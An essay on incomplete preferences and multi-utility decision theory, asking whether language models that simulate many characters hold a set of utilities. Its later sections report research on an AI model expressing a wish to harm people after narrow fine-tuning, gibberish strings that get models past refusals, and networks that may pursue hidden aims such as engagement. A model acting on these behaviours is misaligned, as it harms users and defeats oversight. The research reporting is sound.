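The rankings $A^+ > A > Q$ and $A^+ > Q > A$ agree only that $A^+$ is above $A$ and $Q$, so the order dimension is two. $B$ is incomparable with all three, and we can add it without a third ranking by putting it at the bottom of the first and at the top of the second. The results, $A^+ > A > Q > B$ and $B > A^+ > Q > A$, are the rankings that $u_1$ and $u_2$ give.

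The same method works for an agent with no preferences among a thousand options. Any complete ranking of the options and its reverse disagree about every pair, so together they represent the agent exactly. Two opposed rankings can therefore produce a great many gaps in preference, and the number of gaps is a poor guide to the number of utilities.

Candeal gives an example of a pattern of preferences that requires a third utility. It has six options, which we can read as jobs. Three have one perk each: good pay, a short commute or pleasant colleagues. The other three have two of these perks each. The agent prefers one job to another only if the first has all of the second's perks and at least one more, so it doesn't rank the job with only good pay against the job with the other two perks.

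Some function in the set must then score good pay alone above the other two perks together, since otherwise the agent would rank the two-perk job at least as high. By the same reasoning, some function must score a short commute alone above good pay with pleasant colleagues. These can't be the same function, because it would have to satisfy

$$u(\text{pay}) > u(\text{commute, colleagues}) \ge u(\text{commute}) > u(\text{pay, colleagues}) \ge u(\text{pay}),$$

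which puts $u(\text{pay})$ above itself. The third perk needs a function of its own for the same reason. Three functions also suffice, one for each perk, with the value 1 for jobs that have the perk and 0 for jobs that lack it.

With n perks, it takes n utility functions to represent the ranking of the jobs with one perk and the jobs with all but one. Candeal also describes an infinite version, in which each low option is below every high option except its own partner. No finite set of utility functions represents that ranking, but an infinite set of functions with values 0 and 1 does.

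The claim that a model has some set of utilities rules out almost no pattern of preferences over sure outcomes, but six outcomes can refute the claim that it has two utilities. This refutation is fragile in practice because it depends on three incomparable pairs and six strict preferences, all of which an experimenter has to infer from choice frequencies.

### One utility and several probabilities

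So far, the agent has known the probabilities but lacked a single scale of value. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) describes an agent who has a single utility function but can't settle on one probability distribution. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't.

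The model has a finite set of states, exactly one of which is the true one, and the agent doesn't know which. An act is an option that gives a result in each state. Bewley starts from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's axioms for expected utility with subjective probabilities and drops completeness, except that the agent must still be able to rank results once it knows the state. The axioms then yield a utility function u and a closed, convex set Π of probability distributions over the states, such that

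$$f \succ g \iff E_\pi[u(f)] > E_\pi[u(g)] \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

The distributions in Π agree about events with known probabilities, such as the toss of a fair coin, and differ only about other events. If Π contains just one distribution, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

Suppose a ticket pays \$100 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and the agent's probabilities for the event run from 0.4 to 0.6. For simplicity, let utility equal money. Buying the ticket at price $p$ gives an expected gain of $100\pi - p$, where $\pi$ is now the probability of the event. Selling it at that price gives an expected gain of $p - 100\pi$, because the seller owes \$100 if the event happens.

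| Price | Gain from buying, π = 0.4 | Gain from buying, π = 0.6 | Gain from selling, π = 0.4 | Gain from selling, π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$30 | +10 | +30 | −10 | −30 |
| \$50 | −10 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| \$70 | −30 | −10 | +30 | +10 |

The agent prefers buying to doing nothing only if the price is below \$40, and selling only if it is above \$60. From \$40 to \$60, it prefers neither trade. This range includes both end prices because Bewley requires a strict gain under every distribution. An agent with the single probability 0.5 would be indifferent at \$50 and would want to trade at every other price. Bewley's agent still doesn't prefer to buy when the price is cut from \$50 to \$45, so it passes the sweetening test for incomparability.

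Bewley wanted to explain why people disagree so often and bet so rarely. Two people with the single probabilities 0.50 and 0.52 should be willing to bet with each other at a price of \$51. Bewley's agents bet only if one agent's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. Our agent would find no acceptable price with someone whose range is 0.5 to 0.7, but could agree on any price between \$60 and \$70 with someone whose range is 0.7 to 0.8.

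A refusal to trade doesn't by itself show that preferences are incomplete. Bewley contrasts his model with one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose agent also has a set of distributions but has complete preferences, because it values each act at its lowest expected utility. This agent also does nothing at every price from \$40 to \$60, but it does so because it strictly prefers doing nothing to trading. At \$50, for example, it values both buying and selling at −10.

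The two models differ when the agent must choose between the ticket and cash. The cautious agent values the ticket at \$40 and takes any larger sum instead. For Bewley's agent, the ticket is incomparable with every sum strictly between \$40 and \$60, so its preferences alone don't determine whether it takes the ticket or the cash. Bewley also assumes that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative, but this is a rule of choice and isn't part of the representation.

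Gaps in belief can also cancel out when two options are combined. Suppose a second ticket pays \$100 if the event does not happen, and each ticket costs \$45. The agent does not prefer buying either ticket alone to doing nothing, because each has an expected loss of \$5 under one of the extreme distributions. Both tickets together cost \$90 and pay \$100 whatever happens, so tossing a fair coin to decide which one to buy has an expected gain of \$5 under every distribution. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to doing nothing. The two tickets and doing nothing follow the same pattern as A, B and Q, with probabilities in place of utilities.

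Some experimental evidence suggests that people have such preferences. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choices in which certain patterns fit Bewley's model and conflict with models that assume completeness. They report evidence for incomplete preferences that come from assigning several probabilities to an ambiguous event.

### Telling beliefs from tastes

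Uncertain tastes can produce the same kind of gap in prices. Suppose the ticket pays \$100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and the agent has two utility functions for money, $m$ and $\sqrt m$. Under the first, the ticket is worth a sure \$50. Under the second, its expected utility is 5, the same as that of a sure \$25. The ticket is therefore incomparable with any sum strictly between \$25 and \$50, even though the agent is certain the coin is fair.

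Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two sources of incompleteness "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". Bewley's model describes the first. For the second, they give axioms under which the agent has one probability distribution and a set of utility functions. This model extends the theorem for lotteries to uncertain events. They also show that, given independence and continuity, partial completeness jointly characterises the two models. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give axioms for agents whose beliefs and tastes are both incomplete. In the working-paper version, they obtain Bewley's model and the model with complete beliefs as special cases.

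Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows how to choose questions that isolate each source of incompleteness. He assumes the agent is sure which prize is best and which is worst, and sets their utilities at 1 and 0.

To test beliefs, the experimenter offers a choice between two options that each give either the best prize or the worst. The first gives the best prize if some event happens, and the second gives it with a known probability p. Whichever utility function we use, the first option's expected utility is the probability of the event and the second's is p, so only beliefs can make the two incomparable. By changing the event and keeping the prizes fixed, the experimenter can map the agent's range of probabilities.

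To measure tastes, the experimenter asks the agent to compare a third prize for certain with a known chance p of the best prize. Neither option depends on the state, so the agent's probabilities for events don't affect the comparison. The values of p at which the agent has no preference give the range of utilities for the third prize. The experimenter then repeats the question with other prizes, still using known chances.

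Nau takes a numerical example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that shows what these questions can't settle. The two states are rain and dry. In one point of view, rain has a probability of 0.1 and a middle prize has a utility of 0.1. In the other, rain has a probability of 0.3 and the middle prize has a utility of 0.4. The expected utilities of three options are as follows.

| Option | First view | Second view |
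|---|---|---|
| Best prize if it rains, worst if dry | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Middle prize for certain | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Middle prize if dry, worst if it rains | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The first option's expected utility depends only on beliefs and the second's only on tastes. From these two alone, an observer would learn that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3 and the utility of the middle prize is between 0.1 and 0.4, but not which belief goes with which taste. The third option's expected utility depends on the pairing. If every belief could go with every taste, it would run from $0.7\times0.1=0.07$ to $0.9\times0.4=0.36$, but with the original pairs it runs only from 0.09 to 0.28. Both views therefore prefer a known 30% chance of the best prize to the third option, whereas an agent who allows every pairing has no preference between them.

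Pairs of a belief and a taste are hard to work with mathematically because the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. Suppose we average the two views' expected utilities for each prize in each state. The average gives rain a probability of 0.2, but it values the middle prize at 0.325 if it rains and at about 0.231 if it's dry, so it has no single taste for that prize. It still preserves every preference the two views share, so the separating surfaces that produced utility functions for lotteries can also produce averages like this one.

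Nau shows that Anscombe and Aumann's axiom against state-dependent tastes is strong enough when preferences are complete but too weak when they are incomplete. The axiom extends a preference between two prizes from one event to others, and an agent with many gaps in its preferences may have few such preferences to extend. In one of Nau's examples, the usual axioms guarantee an act an expected utility of only 0.5, although every pair of a probability distribution and a utility function consistent with the agent's stated preferences gives it at least 0.564. He removes this difference with a stronger axiom.

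More basically, the questions about beliefs measure probabilities only if the best prize is equally valuable in every state. Suppose all of an agent's points of view give an event a probability of 0.5. From one, the prize is worth 1.5 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, and from another it is worth only two thirds as much. The first implies betting as though the probability were 0.6, and the second as though it were 0.4. This is the same range as in the ticket example, even though all the points of view agree on the probability. Nau calls the assumption that tastes don't depend on the state "ultimately arbitrary and untestable" from choices of this kind.

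An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking, without offering prizes, which of two events is more likely. *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) characterises the incomplete answers that fit a set of probability distributions, where one event counts as at least as likely as another exactly when every distribution agrees. But such an answer is a statement about the world and may not match the beliefs that guide choices. Karni and Vierø use choices instead, and propose separate measures of incompleteness in beliefs and in tastes, with payment schemes that give people a reason to reveal each truthfully.

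### Characters who differ in both

The distinction matters for a model that simulates characters, because characters in text differ in both what they expect and what they want. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model says yes in half of its runs. The answers might come from characters who agree about how bad it would be to lose the money but disagree about whether the restaurant will succeed. Or they might come from characters who all give the restaurant a one-in-three chance of succeeding but differ in how much they would mind the loss. Only the second case is evidence for a set of utilities, and the answers to this one question can't distinguish the two cases.

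Differences in belief affect the characters' choices less when gambles have stated chances, as long as every character accepts those chances. A suspicious character may assume that a stranger's coin is loaded. Portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, like those in Buchanan and Foster's experiments, also leave less for the characters to disagree about than named companies do. Another way to separate beliefs from tastes is to give the model evidence about the event and ask again. If the characters all accept the evidence and agree on the chances, differences in their rankings that came from beliefs should disappear, and those that came from tastes should remain.

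Agreement can also mislead. Suppose two characters are considering a move to a town that may or may not grow. The first thinks growth has a probability of 0.8 and likes big cities, so a large town is worth 1 and a small one 0. The second thinks growth has a probability of 0.2 and likes quiet places, so a large town is worth 0 and a small one 1. If staying put is worth 0.5 to each, both prefer to move, with an expected utility of 0.8. A mixture of these two characters would recommend the move in every run, and an observer might conclude that it has a firm preference. But the agreement depends on which beliefs are paired with which tastes, since the first character's belief combined with the second's taste gives the move an expected utility of only 0.2. If the user adds that the town will certainly grow, and both characters believe it, the second will prefer to stay and the two will no longer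 agree.

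## What happens when the utilities disagree

How an agent handles an unranked pair depends on a decision rule that the theorems don't supply. Two agents with the same $u_1$ and $u_2$ can behave very differently, and under some rules an observer would have no reason to suspect a second utility.

The table applies six rules to the running example. All six give the same result in the last column, because both utility functions assign the fair coin toss between A and B a higher value than Q.

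| Rule | A or B | A+ or B | Q or A | Q or B | Q or coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | whichever it has | whichever it has | whichever it has | whichever it has | coin toss |
| Defer | neither | neither | neither | neither | coin toss |
| Draw $u_1$ or $u_2$ with equal chances | 50% each | 50% each | 50% each | 50% each | coin toss |
| Add $u_1$ and $u_2$ with equal weights | B | A+ | A | B | coin toss |
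| Maximise the worst case | A | A+ | Q | Q | coin toss |
| Follow the majority, with 60% of the votes for $u_1$ | A | A+ | A | Q | coin toss |

### Rules that leave the gap visible

Under Bewley's inertia assumption, an agent gives up what it has only for something it prefers, so it keeps whichever of A and B it starts with. Sweetening A to A+ doesn't change this. The incompleteness shows up as this dependence on the starting point, so an experimenter who always started the agent with A would miss it and record a firm preference for A.

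Requiring a minimum gain before switching can produce the same choices as inertia. Suppose an agent has a single utility v, the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$, and swaps only for a gain of more than 0.07. The values of A, B and A+ are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, so it keeps A when offered B and keeps B when offered A or A+, but swaps A for A+. These choices match those of the agent with two utilities. The two can be told apart by offering the coin toss in exchange for Q. The agent with two utilities accepts, but an agent with one expected utility and a fixed threshold can't accept if it won't give up Q for A or for B, because the gain from the toss is the average of two gains that were both too small.

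Inertia also needs a status quo. A prompt that just lists A and B doesn't supply one, so the rule doesn't determine a choice. An experimenter could write a status quo into the prompt, but the model might then favour that option because of the wording.

Deferral shows the disagreement most directly. The agent declines to choose between A and B, declines again between A+ and B, and takes A+ over A. But this pattern can appear only if the agent is allowed to decline, and a language model that has to answer with one letter can't decline. Even a model that can decline may do so for other reasons, such as training against giving financial advice.

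Under the third rule, the agent draws one of its utilities at random and maximizes it, which produces a stable choice frequency. If it draws $u_1$ with probability 0.7, it picks A over B in 70% of trials, and A+ over B equally often. Further improvements to A make no difference until A overtakes B on $u_2$, when the frequency jumps to 100%. This rule gives the weights a meaning they lacked in the theorems, because each weight is now the probability of drawing a particular utility, and multiplying $u_1$ by ten doesn't affect the agent's choices.

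People often choose differently from the same options on different occasions. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe two common interpretations. One is that preferences are random and each choice reveals one of them, as in this rule. The other is that preferences are stable and the randomness comes from something else.

An agent that draws a new utility function for each choice can end up with something worse on both functions than what it started with. Suppose it has A+, and an experimenter offers to swap A+ for B and then to swap whatever the agent has for A. If the agent is equally likely to draw either function at each offer, it accepts B half the time and then gives up B for A half the time, so it ends with A in a quarter of runs. If A+ is A plus some cash, the agent has lost the cash in those runs. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*,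 shows that systematically randomising between incomparable options can lead to losses of this kind, and that an agent can avoid them by deliberately selecting one of the options. Drawing once for the whole sequence also avoids this particular loss, since an agent using $u_1$ never gives up A+ and an agent using $u_2$ takes B and keeps it.

### Rules that hide it

An agent that adds its utilities with fixed weights has complete preferences. With equal weights, it chooses B over A and A+ over B, as any agent with the single utility v would. An observer could not tell from its choices, among lotteries or sure outcomes, that v was built from two functions.

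Sweetening changes the choice between A and B only if the weight on $u_1$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. At a weight of 0.3, the agent picks B over both A and A+, yet its preferences are complete. An unchanged answer after sweetening is therefore evidence of incomplete preferences only if the agent was undecided between A and B to begin with.

Majority rule can hide the gap even more thoroughly. If $u_1$ has 60% of the votes, it wins every disagreement and $u_2$ has no effect on behaviour. If the votes are split equally, A and B tie and the agent needs another rule to choose between them. With three or more functions, majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

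Maximising the worst case means scoring each option by the lower of its two utilities, which gives 0.40 to A+, 0.35 to Q, 0.30 to A and 0.20 to B. This ranking is complete, so choices among sure outcomes look like those of an ordinary agent. The difference appears when lotteries are included. The agent prefers Q to both A and B, but prefers a coin toss between A and B to Q, which no single expected utility allows. An observer could conclude from these choices that independence fails, though other theories that drop independence could also explain them. The rule also requires the two utilities to share a common scale. Multiplying $u_1$ by ten raises the worst case for B from 0.20 to 0.80 but leaves A at 0.30, which reverses the choice between them.

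*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) gives a reason for using two of these rules together. Danan asks how a society should rank risky options when its members' own preferences may be incomplete, and proves that, given his other axioms, no ranking can satisfy both completeness and independence. Keeping independence leads to unanimity across a set of weighted sums of utilities. Keeping completeness, along with some aversion to inequality, leads to scoring each option by the lowest of those sums. Because completeness lets the ranking guide every decision and independence makes the guidance coherent, Danan suggests applying unanimity first and using the worst case when unanimity gives no answer.

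Our agent makes the same choices under the two-stage procedure as it would by comparing worst cases alone, because the worst case never reverses a unanimous ranking. Danan also considers a less cautious fallback, which scores an option by α times its worst value plus 1 − α times its best. A then scores 0.6 − 0.3α and B scores 0.8 − 0.6α, so the agent takes A if α is above two thirds and B if it is below. An observer who saw only this choice could learn something about the fallback, but not about the gap in the agent's preferences that made it necessary.

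### When nearly all the utilities agree

Unanimity requires every utility to rank x above y, which no finite experiment can confirm. An experimenter who counts x as preferred to y when the model chooses x in at least 95% of trials uses near-unanimity instead. If the model's choice in each trial maximizes a randomly drawn utility, this rule counts x as better when utilities with at least 95% of the weight rank it above y.

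This makes the weights matter again. In the earlier crowd, 98 of the 100 characters had v, and the other two were enough to leave four of the six pairs unranked. At a threshold of 95%, the crowd ranks all six pairs, giving the same order as v: A+, B, A, Q.

The cost is transitivity. Take ten characters with equal weight and three options:

| Characters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Eight | x, y, z |
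| One | y, z, x |
| One | z, x, y |

Nine of the ten utilities rank x above y, and nine rank y above z. Only eight rank x above z, because the two exceptions both rank z above x. At a threshold of 90%, x is better than y and y is better than z, but x and z are unranked.

If utilities with at least a share t of the weight rank A above B, and utilities with at least a share t rank B above C, then at most 2(1 − t) of the weight fails to support both comparisons. The remaining utilities, with at least 2t − 1 of the weight, support both, so by transitivity they rank A above C. This guarantees at least 80% support for A over C when t is 90%, and at least 90% when t is 95%. Each further comparison in a chain can lower the guarantee by another 1 − t.

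A long enough chain of preferences can form a cycle, even when each link has near-unanimous support. Suppose ten characters rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting at a different point. The first ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, and so on. Nine of the ten characters put option 1 above option 2, nine put 2 above 3, and the pattern continues to option 10, which nine put above 1. A 90% threshold can therefore produce a cycle of strict preferences. The cycle needs at least ten options at that threshold, or twenty at 95%, because every character must disagree with at least one link and each link can have only a small share of dissenters. In an experiment with a dozen options, a true 95% rule could leave the ends of a chain unranked but could not produce a cycle.

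Any relation with a multi-utility representation is transitive. Near-unanimity can fail to be transitive, so it may have no such representation even when the choices come from a set of utilities. Finding that a model's 95% relation isn't transitive therefore doesn't show that the model lacks such a set.

### Coalitions of utilities

The form that does fit near-unanimity comes from Hara and colleagues, who asked what remains of expected utility theory without completeness, transitivity or continuity. They keep only independence and reflexivity. Any such relation has a family $\mathcal U$ of sets of utility functions, which they call coalitions, such that

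$$p \succsim q \iff \text{every } U \in \mathcal U \text{ contains some } u \text{ with } E_p(u) \ge E_q(u).$$

A coalition blocks p in favour of q if all its members give q the higher expected utility. p is at least as good as q if no coalition blocks p in favour of q. Hara and colleagues require the utility functions to be continuous and bounded and the coalitions to be convex. Leonetti proves a version without these requirements for lotteries with finitely many prizes.

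For the ten characters and the 90% threshold, let the coalitions be all 45 pairs of characters. Every pair contains someone who finds x at least as good as y exactly when at most one character dissents, which is the 90% rule. With unequal weights and a threshold t, the coalitions are all groups that carry more than 1 − t of the weight. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with a third doesn't change how any character ranks them, so the share of agreement stays the same.

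If every coalition has a single member, the formula becomes ordinary unanimity. If there is only one coalition, containing all the functions, p is at least as good as q whenever at least one function ranks p at least as high as q. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ in one coalition, A and B are each at least as good as the other, and so are A+ and B, so the agent counts as indifferent on both pairs although it strictly prefers A+ to A. The utilities disagree as before, but the disagreements now produce ties that aren't transitive instead of gaps in the ranking. An observer may not be able to tell from choices alone which description to use.

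The structure of the family determines which axioms hold. Preferences are complete exactly when they can be represented by a family in which every two coalitions share a member. Majority rule among three characters meets this condition because its coalitions are the three possible pairs, and any two of those overlap. With ten characters, many of the 45 pairs don't overlap, which is why gaps remain at 90%. If preferences are complete, continuous and free of strict cycles, Hara and colleagues show that the family can be chosen so that one function belongs to every coalition. That function assigns a higher value to the preferred option in every strict preference, so strict preferences can't form a cycle.

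Even preferences without cycles can mislead an experimenter who asks for prices. Hara and colleagues show that an agent of this last kind may strictly prefer one money lottery to another and still set a lower minimum selling price for it. They conclude that inferring preferences from stated prices is suspect, which is a reason to ask models for direct choices instead. In the version published in 2019, they recommend the coalitional form for a decision-maker made up of distinct individuals, where transitivity routinely fails. A model that simulates many characters might be such a decision-maker, if its characters have expected utilities.

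### A committee with vetoes

A committee that follows unanimity and inertia moves from its current option to another only if no member objects. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed such committees in *Why Subagents?* (2019) as a model of agents with incomplete preferences. Four years later he wrote *Why Not Subagents?* with David Lorell to explain why he had changed his mind.

The first argument answers the familiar claim that a system which doesn't maximise a utility function must waste resources or let others exploit it. Wentworth's counterexample was a financial market, whose traders each have a utility function and accept only trades that suit them. The market has no single utility function, but nobody can lead it through a cycle of losing trades, because any trader who would be made worse off refuses. He also argued that any system with incomplete preferences that others can't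 exploit can be viewed as a committee of this kind. Every preorder can be represented by a set of utility functions, so such a description is always available and doesn't establish that the members exist inside the system.

The second argument is that the members could do better. In its main example, two people share a pizza and have the same pattern of preferences as our two utilities, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as A+ and anchovy as B. One vetoes any move from A to B and the other vetoes any move from B to A+, so the committee can stay at A even though two swaps would bring it to A+, which both prefer. Each could agree to give up their veto if the other does the same.

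Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on which offers the committee receives. Suppose that in 20% of runs the committee starts with A and receives one offer, B. In the other 80%, it starts with B and receives one offer, A+.

| Arrangement | Ends with A | Ends with A+ | Ends with B | Average $u_1$ | Average $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes stand | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Neither veto stands | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
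| Randomised contract | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Dropping both vetoes is very good for $u_1$ and bad for $u_2$, because the committee gives up B far more often than it gains it. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising instead. The first member always allows the move from A to B, and the second allows the move from B to A+ with probability one quarter, decided by a random draw when they sign. Both members gain, because B is as common as before and all the runs that would have ended with A in effect end with A+. The same method works more generally because B's share rises continuously with the first probability and falls continuously with the second, so some combination of the two keeps it fixed.

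The opportunity for a contract arises whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. If there is no such trio, the remaining gaps behave like ties. The options then fall into groups, with no preferences within a group and a complete order among the groups, so numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee free to make contracts will keep making them until it acts like a single utility maximiser.

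Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and they list several weak points. The members have to agree about which offers are likely, and bargaining must not break down. Both kinds of offer must have some chance of arriving, so the contract achieves nothing if no one will ever offer to swap B for A+. The strangest assumption is that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this can happen if someone else designs the preferences in advance, or if evolution or training shapes them.

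### The objection about the decision rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in preferences to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down, and the contract argument threatened that plan. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents*, he objects that the argument covers only one decision rule, a short-sighted veto. He proposes another, called Caprice, in which the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another available one has a result that is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one, then picks arbitrarily from the rest.

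Suppose the agent has A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+. The agent does not keep A, because the two swaps together lead to A+. It therefore makes the first swap and ends with either B or A+. It still has no preference between those two, so a contract could not improve the outcome.

Wentworth answers that real agents don't know which trades they will get. Thornley extends the rule to cover this by having the agent compare lotteries. If the agent has a one-half chance of being offered A+ after the first swap, then swapping and accepting A+ when possible gives an expected 0.45 on $u_1$ and 0.60 on $u_2$. Keeping A gives 0.60 and 0.30. Neither option is better on both utilities, so the agent may keep A.

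Another commenter finds this unsatisfying and suggests that the agent should always swap. Keeping A is worse if the offer of A+ would have come, and if it wouldn't have come, A is merely unranked against B. Thornley replies that this reasoning leads to cyclic preferences. Let B+ be a little better than B, and let A− and B− be a little worse than A and B, with every version of A unranked against every version of B. One lottery gives A+ on heads and B− on tails, and another gives B+ on heads and A− on tails. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another whenever its result is better in one state and unranked in the other. It then prefers B to the first lottery because of tails, the first lottery to A because of heads, A to the second lottery because of tails, and the second lottery to B because of heads. Having cyclic preferences like these is worse than having gaps.

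*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* treats the question more formally, using the set of prospects an agent is permitted to pick. If one of these prospects can improve without changing which prospects are permitted, the agent has a gap between the permitted prospects. This is the sweetening test applied to a choice rule.

Thornley's objection seems right about agents that plan ahead. They can avoid the loss without completing their preferences, so the loss gives them no reason to do so. Agents that don't plan ahead never learn that A+ was within reach, so they have no reason of their own to complete their preferences either. Thornley accepts that a designer planning on behalf of a short-sighted agent might want to complete its preferences, but adds that this depends on the offers. If routes from A to B to A+ and from B to A to B+ are equally likely, committing the agent to A or to B leaves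 its chance of missing an improvement at one half.

Thornley also concedes two problems for his own rule. First, the agent must not end up with anything worse than an option it has turned down, so each arbitrary choice restricts later ones, and its behaviour may become more complete over time. Second, an agent with gaps in its preferences seems to have no preference against losing them. If it came to prefer A to B, it would choose A, which it doesn't currently consider worse than B. Thornley calls this a serious limitation.

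The designer's version of the argument is the relevant one for a language model, because sampling an answer gives two simulated characters no way to make a contract before the first question. Training could have a similar effect to a contract if it rewarded the final results of long sequences of trades, and the model lost reward by refusing B when B was a step towards A+. If training scores each answer separately, there is no obvious reason for the gaps in the model's preferences to close.

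## Does a model that simulates many characters have a set of utilities?

The idea that a language model has several utilities starts from its training data, which is text by many people who disagreed about a great deal. A model that predicts this text well has to infer from the opening of a document what sort of person is writing, because that affects what is likely to come next.

### Many authors, many characters

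Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and no author label. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article.

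The network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, since one article it generates may contradict another. Andreas describes models of real text in the same way. Agents with beliefs and desires are drawn from a population, form intentions and write, and a language model learns a smoothed version of the distribution of their texts. This account pairs beliefs with desires, as Nau pairs probabilities with tastes, so two characters may disagree because they differ in either.

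*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, separates the trained network, which it calls a simulator, from the characters in its output. The network doesn't share its characters' goals, because it would just as readily produce a character with the opposite ones.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the model doesn't commit to one character in advance. They compare it to a player in twenty questions who never picks an object and just gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If asked twice to reveal the object, the player may name two different things. Similarly, a conversation is consistent with many characters at once, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

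A choice experiment works like this too. The model need not select a character and then look up that character's utility. If the answer is one letter, only the letter is drawn at random, and "drawing a persona" is a way of describing each letter's probability.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how they think some of this variety survives the second stage of training that commercial assistants go through. In their account, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, gives it a distribution over personas. Post-training then adjusts the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. Each example is evidence about the Assistant, so personas that would probably have given the trained answer gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a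 distribution, and the text of each conversation shifts it further.

If this updating followed Bayes' rule exactly, the weight of persona k after training on answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ would be

$$P(k \mid \text{training}) \;\propto\; P(k)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, k).$$

Suppose two personas start with equal weight, and one gives each trained answer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, so they reach about 58 to 1 after ten examples and about 3,300 to 1 after twenty, though the second persona's weight never reaches zero. If two personas would give the same answers to every training prompt, but one would take the well-paid job and the other the job near family, training doesn't change their relative weights. Post-training could therefore settle whether the Assistant is honest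 but leave open many choices that no example covered. This is only a sketch, since Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to treat post-training as nothing more than conditioning a predictive model.

The main evidence offered for the persona-mixture reading is that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. Models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it also expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Both results make sense if training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking. For example, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, so that writing it no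 longer suggests malice, the wider effect disappears.

Studies of models' internal activity fit this account. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity controlling the harmful behaviour. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers can detect emotional content in models as accurately before post-training as after it. But reused concepts are weaker evidence than reused characters, and Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at detecting representations that come from pre-training.

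Some model behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Other models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limited ability, as when an author writes a character badly. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute. For preferences, it means that two inconsistent choices may come from two characters or from a poor portrayal of one.

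Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is neutral and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas in a way that serves an aim none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. The mixture weights would then reflect that aim, and choice frequencies could change to suit the user while every persona's utility stayed the same.

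One experiment by Marks and colleagues is evidence against the purely neutral engine. They had models continue text in which the user says a coin flip will decide whether the Assistant gets a task it usually prefers or a harmful one it usually avoids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of the text, the model before post-training usually gave the two results about equally often. The Assistant's preference thus seems to affect text in the user's voice too, though Marks and colleagues note that the Assistant's traits may simply leak into other characters.

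### Locating the Assistant among the characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters by the internal activity of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) as they played them. Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and oracle, and answered the same 240 questions under each of five prompts per role. After another model had removed answers that were out of character, Lu and colleagues averaged the activity for each role and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation.

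The main direction was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures are at one end. Evaluators and consultants are at the other, and the default Assistant is close to that extreme. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average activity and the average for the other roles. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant made the model more likely to stop identifying as an AI. In one case Qwen, told to act as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Keeping activity from moving too far from the Assistant's end reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful character, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

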